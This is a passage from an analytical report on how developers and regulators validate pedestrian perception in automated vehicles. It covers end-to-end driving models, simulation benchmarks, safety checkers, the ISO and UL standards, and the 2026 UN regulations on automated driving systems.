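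| **NVIDIA** | A conventional stack safeguards the learned driver | Architecture descriptions and research results | Reasoning models for rare situations; certified cybersecurity processes | TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, on processes and electronic systems |

The companies in the table are not entirely comparable, since Waymo runs a service, Aurora runs trucks and the other two mainly sell technology. Even so, none of the documents described here gives a miss rate, with its uncertainty, for a defined object, distance and ODD, which the linking argument of Salay and colleagues requires.

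### When there is no perception output to test

All the evidence on detectors so far depends on a boundary inside the software, where perception passes its object list to the planner. The 2019 white paper also assumes this boundary.

Many developers have since moved or removed the boundary. In the release notes for version 12 of its supervised driving software, which reached customers in 2024, Tesla said that a single end-to-end network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city streets. Also in 2024, Waymo's researchers presented EMMA, a research model built on Google's Gemini that turns camera images and text into a driving path.

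If a pure end-to-end model drives toward a pedestrian, engineers can see its path but not whether it failed to detect her, misjudged her speed or expected her to stop. Uber's log from the Tempe crash recorded the system's classification of the pedestrian several times a second, so investigators could follow how it changed, but a pure end-to-end model would have left no such record.

Losing the object list affects several steps of the safety argument. Engineers can't measure recall and precision or apply Salay and colleagues' calculation from missed frames to crashes. They also can't insert artificial perception errors into a planner test. After retraining, they can't retest only the detector and reuse the old planner results, because the planner may have changed too.

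### What developers offer instead

One replacement is an auxiliary output from an additional part of the network, called a head, which engineers train to report objects or lanes from the same internal values that the model uses to plan its path. UniAD, an influential research model from 2023, performs tracking, mapping and prediction before planning. EMMA can also report objects and road layout, and Waymo's researchers found that training it on these two tasks together with planning improved all three. In December 2025, Waymo described a larger model for its robotaxis that is trained end to end but still produces explicit objects and road elements.

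A detection head gives engineers an output to compare with reference data, but the planned path doesn't have to depend on that output. Suppose a car should yield in 1,000 pedestrian crossings and fails in 20. The head misses the pedestrian in 15 crossings, including only 5 of the 20 where the car fails to yield. Recall would be 98.5 percent, but the missed detections could explain only a quarter of the failures. Engineers can test whether the path depends on the pedestrian by removing her from the image and running the model again. If the path stays the same, she was not affecting it, whatever the head reported.

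Some newer models output a written reason for each maneuver. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, a 2025 model that combines images, language and driving, improved planning accuracy by up to 12 percent on difficult cases compared with a version that produced only paths. A model can generate the text "slowing for the pedestrian" along with a path that doesn't slow down, so the developers also trained Alpamayo-R1 to match its paths to its reasons, which raised their measure of consistency by 37 percent. The text helps with debugging, but it is weak evidence of what caused the maneuver.

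Testing the path directly can be misleading, because a model without perception can score well. In an open-loop test, engineers feed the model a recording and measure how far its path lies from the one the human driver took. In 2023, researchers at Baidu tested AD-MLP, a model that received no camera images, only the car's own recent motion and a rough command such as "turn left". On nuScenes, its average path error was about 20 percent lower than that of models with perception. Most of the recorded driving was easy to extrapolate, and when a human driver is already slowing for a pedestrian, a model can continue the braking without any information about the pedestrian.

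Closed-loop simulation removes that shortcut, because the model has to start the braking itself. Bench2Drive, a benchmark from 2024, uses 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, each with a difficult situation:

| Model | Average path error, open loop | Routes completed successfully, closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP, without images | 3.64 m | 0% |
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 16% |
| TCP-traj | 1.70 m | 30% |

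TCP-traj had more than twice UniAD's path error but completed almost twice as many routes. In 2025 SimLingo, a camera-based model, completed about 67 percent of the routes. These research models were tested on deliberately hard routes, so the figures don't describe commercial cars, but they show that a safety case cannot rest on open-loop path errors.

Closed-loop testing of an end-to-end model requires simulated sensor data that respond to every maneuver, whereas a modular planner can be tested with a simulated object list. Developers increasingly generate the sensor data with neural networks. In February 2026, Waymo announced such a simulator, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which produces camera and lidar data and can create scenes the fleet has never recorded. But it also reintroduces the problem of domain mismatch, which now affects tests of the whole driving system rather than perception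 alone.

A separate safety checker lets a company rest its safety argument on a simpler component. NVIDIA's parallel stack is one example, and Waymo has described an onboard layer that validates the path its model proposes. A checker may only need to detect obstacles, without classifying them, but it has to detect them itself. If it relies on internal values from the model it supervises, it can miss the same obstacle the model misses.

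The checker also has to accept good plans. If the model produces ten plans a second and the checker wrongly rejects one in 100,000, it intervenes needlessly about once every 2.8 hours. Engineers can use reference data to measure how often the checker accepts bad plans and how often it rejects good ones. An end-to-end car with an independent checker therefore still has a perception component that needs to be validated, although a smaller one.

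That leaves statistics for the whole vehicle, which don't depend on how the software works, but small fleets take longer to collect them. Waymo's fleet drives enough in three and a half weeks to compare its record on serious crashes with that of human drivers. A developer with 100 cars would need almost eight months, even if they drove day and night at 25 miles an hour.

### Is modular evidence necessary?

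The argument for testing perception separately is that some important situations are rare on the road. To check whether a new release recognizes wheelchair users, a developer can run the detector overnight on 3,000 independent recordings of them. If it misses nobody, the result supports a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. The whole fleet might need years to meet that many wheelchair users in situations where a miss would matter, and those people would be exposed to the risk of the test. In 2016, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye made a related argument about training, describing problems in which learning end to end takes exponentially more examples than learning the intermediate steps separately.

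Defenders of end-to-end models can reply that the boundary between perception and planning is a poor place to measure safety. In the Tempe crash and several of Waymo's recalls, detection worked and a later stage failed. An object list also discards information that a human driver would use, such as a glance over the shoulder or a driver waving someone across. A model that passes such details to the planner may drive more safely but do worse on a detection test, and a developer who chose between models using that test would then pick the less safe one.

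The second argument shows that modular evidence is insufficient and that a system could be safe without it, but it doesn't provide another way to learn about 3,000 wheelchair users before release. Loba and colleagues partly address this in a 2025 paper by separating "global" acceptance criteria, based on statistics for the whole system, from criteria for particular scenarios. Developers of end-to-end systems can apply both by measuring whether the car yields to a wheelchair user instead of whether a detector draws a box around one.

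For now, the modular developer has an advantage because it can test its detector on recordings of real people. The end-to-end developer has to test how the car responds, and doing that for thousands of dangerous encounters requires a simulator that it must first prove accurate. Until it can prove this, an independent checker and auxiliary outputs tested on real recordings are worth keeping, even if the car would drive just as well without them.

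## From white paper to standards and regulation

Waymo, Aurora and the other developers wrote their safety cases voluntarily and decided themselves what to prove. Standards and regulations give outsiders more say in that decision. Loba and colleagues distinguish conformance, meaning voluntary adherence to a standard, from compliance with a law.

### From technical report to technical specification

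In 2020 ISO incorporated much of the white paper into ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on safety and cybersecurity for automated driving. The report includes all thirteen capabilities, FS_1 to FD_6, under the same labels. A technical report can only provide information, not set requirements.

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, replaced ISO/TR 4804 in April 2025. It is a technical specification, which can set requirements, and its foreword lists their inclusion among the main changes. Both documents are behind a paywall. The free preview of ISO/TS 5083 contains the table of contents, foreword and introduction, so readers who haven't bought it can see which topics the requirements cover but can't read them.

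The table of contents shows how the main parts of the white paper have fared:

| White paper, 2019 | ISO/TS 5083, 2025 |
|---|---|
| A positive risk balance is the overall goal | "Quantitative risk balance" is one of several example solutions for choosing a risk acceptance criterion |
| Twelve principles | A short clause on safety principles, with an annex |
| Thirteen capabilities connect the principles to the hardware and software | "Safety capabilities" are an example solution |
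| Twenty elements, from sensors to the power supply | "Elements defining the design" are an example solution |
| An appendix on neural networks | A 17-page annex on the safety of AI |
| Field monitoring is the third step of testing | A full clause on operation, including software changes, repairs and incidents |

ISO/TS 5083 keeps most of the white paper's ideas but makes several of them optional. Developers have to define acceptance criteria and safety requirements, and can use a risk balance and a list of capabilities to do so. This suits companies with different designs, but two developers who follow ISO/TS 5083 may have less in common than two who followed the white paper.

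The additions include a description of the safety case and a long clause on what the ADS needs from people and organizations around it, such as training for users and instructions for first responders. Cybersecurity no longer appears in the title, though the foreword mentions new connections to it.

None of the document's headings mentions perception or sensors. The main clauses end on page 38, followed by 113 pages of annexes, all marked "informative", meaning they set no requirements. The guidance on AI is in one of them. Validation takes up about two pages of the main text, including one example solution that calculates collision rates. Betschinske and colleagues found a sentence in a draft that uses the usual road testing for Level 2 as the benchmark for Level 3, but only buyers of the final text can check whether it kept that sentence.

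### What three other standards ask of a detector

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, makes more specific demands on perception and applies most directly to a detector that works as designed but still misses someone. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) summarizes the standard's central clauses. Clause 7 calls for developers to identify triggering conditions. Clause 8 covers reducing the risk, for instance until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Clause 9 requires a strategy for verification and validation, clause 10 requires tests of the known hazardous scenarios, and clause 11 requires a search for unknown ones.

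ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. It covers unsafe behavior caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors of AI components. According to Hodge and colleagues, it prescribes objectives and processes but leaves the choice of methods open. It requires synthetic edge cases, which are meant to reveal gaps in the data and in the model, expose behavior that varies from run to run, and test how far the model generalizes.

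UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products. According to Loba and colleagues, it provides criteria for judging whether a safety case is acceptable, but no process for building one.

| | Main demand on a pedestrian detector | Unfamiliar inputs | Deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO 21448** | Find the conditions in which it falls short, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable | Central, through the search for unknown hazardous scenarios | Left to ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard |
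| **ISO/PAS 8800** | Set requirements for the network and its data, and show that it meets them | Synthetic edge cases and tests of generalization | Robustness in general; attacks are not one of the three causes in its scope |
| **UL 4600** | Support every claim about it well enough to convince an assessor | The case must deal with unknowns and track indicators in service | A security plan |

None of the three documents specifies a maximum miss rate. All of them address unfamiliar inputs, but they cover adversarial inputs only loosely. For example, a printed pattern that hides a pedestrian from the perception system produces an inadequate output, so one engineer could bring it under ISO/PAS 8800, but another could reasonably call it a security matter.

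### One pedestrian detector under all of them

This example again uses the pedestrian who steps out between two parked vans in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The figures are invented, except for the overall limit, which Krook and colleagues derived for the most severe collisions.

1. **ISO 21448.** The hazard is that the car brakes too late. The team accepts at most one severe collision per million encounters. It lists triggering conditions, such as low sun, dark clothing and a narrow gap that reveals only part of the body, and tests the car in each. It then uses road driving and simulation to look for conditions that are not on the list.
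2. **ISO/PAS 8800.** The team allows the camera network to be late in one encounter in 1,000, where "late" means more than half a second after the person comes into view. It specifies how many partly hidden people the training and test data must contain. Synthetic scenes then vary the width of the gap and the height of the sun. If the network fails on people who push a stroller out ahead of them, the team collects real images of this and retrains it.
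3. **ISO/SAE 21434.** Security engineers consider whether a pattern on a van door could suppress detections beside it, and how feasible that would be. The SOTIF team has to agree with them on who runs the experiment, since otherwise each team may assume that the other has done so.
4. **UL 4600.** An assessor questions the argument. The camera may be late once in 1,000 encounters, but the limit for the whole car is one in a million. If every late detection by all the sensors together led to a severe collision, lidar and radar could miss at most one in 1,000 of the people whom the camera detects late. Separate tests of each sensor cannot establish this.

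The company has to keep checking its safety case after release. Suppose it compares its camera detections with lidar recordings from 20,000 encounters. The safety case allows 20 late detections in that many encounters, and engineers find 45. If the detector met that limit, the probability of finding 45 or more would be about one in a million. The claim in the safety case is therefore wrong, even though nobody has been hurt, and the company has to correct the detector or the argument.

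This program is demanding, and a company that followed it honestly would learn a lot about its detector. But the company sets its own pass mark, as it does under the white paper. In this case, the mark is one in 1,000.

### Two UN instruments under two treaties

On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, known as WP.29, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. They have much the same content but rest on different treaties:

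| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| **Treaty** | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| **Legal effect** | Countries that apply it recognize one another's approvals | Each country decides how to bring all or part of it into national law |
| **Who reviews the safety case** | A type approval authority, before sale | An assessor, depending on the country's own system |
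| **Status in October 2026** | Not yet in force | Established, but without direct effect on manufacturers |

Press reports gave different dates for the entry into force, from about a month after the vote to January 2027. For Regulation No. 185, the treaty notification from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, 2026, confirms the later date. The contracting parties have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of that period, in late January 2027. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation on that date, will not be bound by it then.

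The global technical regulation has no comparable date. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the vote itself establishes the regulation, after which each party to the 1998 Agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it. A country that cannot do so has to explain why in writing. The United States belongs only to the 1998 Agreement, so the June vote gave American developers no new duties.

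Mutual recognition makes the choice of authority important. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), on a website of vehicle-regulation documents, includes a question from Switzerland about the competence authorities must have. The British delegate answered that the requirement applies only to the authority that grants an approval, not to those that receive it. A manufacturer can therefore have one country judge its evidence on pedestrian detection and then sell the car in others. Without a common numerical criterion, a strict authority and a lenient one could reach different verdicts on the same detector.

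### What manufacturers have to show

According to UN News (2026), manufacturers need an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the ADS. For perception, this could include rules for who may approve a retrained network and how reports of missed pedestrians reach the responsible engineers.

Manufacturers must present a safety case, made up of claims, arguments and evidence, showing that the ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). This benchmark is stricter than the white paper's average driver and addresses Koopman's objection that the average includes drunk drivers.

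The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and test environments have to meet credibility criteria. A proposed amendment from June 2026, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. For the detector, a manufacturer would state, for example, that simulated rain blurs the camera image but leaves the lidar data unchanged.

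Manufacturers must monitor the system after release and report to the authorities. The European Commission has tested possible warning indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The area under the curve (1 is perfect) for distinguishing crashes from normal driving was 0.88 for distance to the vehicle ahead and 0.83 for time to collision. These are good results, but neither indicator can account for a pedestrian the car never detected unless the company later reprocesses the recording with better software.

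A proposal from May 2026 would require storing images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it (summarized by GlobalAutoRegs). The responsible working party, GRVA, adopted the text in revised form. Seven seconds would have covered the whole sequence in the Tempe crash. Images let investigators see whether a person was visible, but to find out why the car did not react, they also need the software's record of what it detected.

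The rules cover perception only briefly. The January draft of the global technical regulation requires an ADS to detect and respond to objects and events but sets no quantitative performance requirements, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The later amendments that GlobalAutoRegs describes deal mainly with fallback, data recording and simulation. They include numbers, such as a deceleration of 4 m/s² in a table on fallback, but no detection rate.

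The drafters did discuss which objects count as road users. In May, the organization Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), experts replied that an annex already lists animal behavior in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the decision. Someone has to decide which objects to list for every detector, and a horse on the road is an unfamiliar input only if horses were left off that list.

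### National duties

The European Union already requires something close to a safety case. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. According to its recitals, these systems are too complex to assess through performance requirements and tests alone. Manufacturers must therefore also document that the automated driving system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its life, and they must have a safety management system.

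In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and has listed the safety case as a possible chapter. The comment period runs until July 31, 2027.

### Process duties or pass marks

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the new rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. One reason is that the same regulation has to cover a motorway pilot and a city robotaxi, which need very different detection ranges. Developers can also optimize for a fixed test, as they can for mAP. And regulators want rules that do not favor any particular technology. The AAMVA (2026), which represents American motor vehicle administrators, supported the draft because it focuses on performance and avoids prescriptive requirements.

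That last reason is not an argument against numerical limits in general. A maximum miss rate is itself a performance requirement, since it leaves the choice of sensors and software to the developer. It would be hard to apply to an end-to-end model that produces no object list, but a regulator could instead limit how often the car fails to yield.

The manufacturers' international association, OICA, praised the rules for bridging the two treaties and different systems of certification, and asked for further harmonization. Companies have an interest in a single safety case that works in many countries. They also benefit from rules that let them propose their own thresholds, although they must then defend those thresholds to an authority.

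In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA gave the rules a more reserved welcome, calling them the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology. British officials have since pointed to a practical weakness in Regulation No. 185, where some requirements have no matching assessment provision and vice versa.

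Much depends on how authorities interpret the "competent and careful" driver. Draft guidance describes this as a general concept, and manufacturers are expected to explain how they define and apply it. An older and narrower UN rule, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, contains a numerical model of such a driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, the car covers 19 meters in that time. Engineers can test against this model, but it assumes that the driver notices the hazard. It does not include how often a careful driver fails to see a pedestrian at all, which is the rate a detector would have to match.

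The new rules set no numerical pass mark, but unlike the white paper, they give authorities the power to refuse approval. If a company's detector misses one crossing pedestrian in 100, an authority can ask why a competent and careful driver would do the same, and refuse approval if the answer is poor. But the authority has to ask for the miss rate, know how the company measured it and be willing to defend its refusal. A numerical pass mark would make the decision depend less on the skill and confidence of the office handling it.

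China published GB 44721:2026, a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, on July 30, 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from July 1, 2027, and to all types a year later. China's delegate had told GRVA in January that the national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions.

### Open work on learned systems

The UN group has until January 2029 to propose amendments, and several of the topics on its list affect perception. Japan wants it to examine end-to-end systems, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause. Britain has raised the possibility of approving an ADS separately from the vehicle. A supplier could then have its perception system assessed once for several carmakers. But it might withhold information from them, and responsibility after a crash could be unclear.

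The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system that would cover data, training, testing, changes and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would avoid product-specific AI tests and a new approval for every model update. This is attractive because companies retrain their networks far more often than an authority could review them. But Waymo's school bus problem came from an ordinary software release. Under the Dutch proposal, only the company's own regression tests could catch such a problem before release, so an auditor would have to check whether those tests include a stopped school bus.
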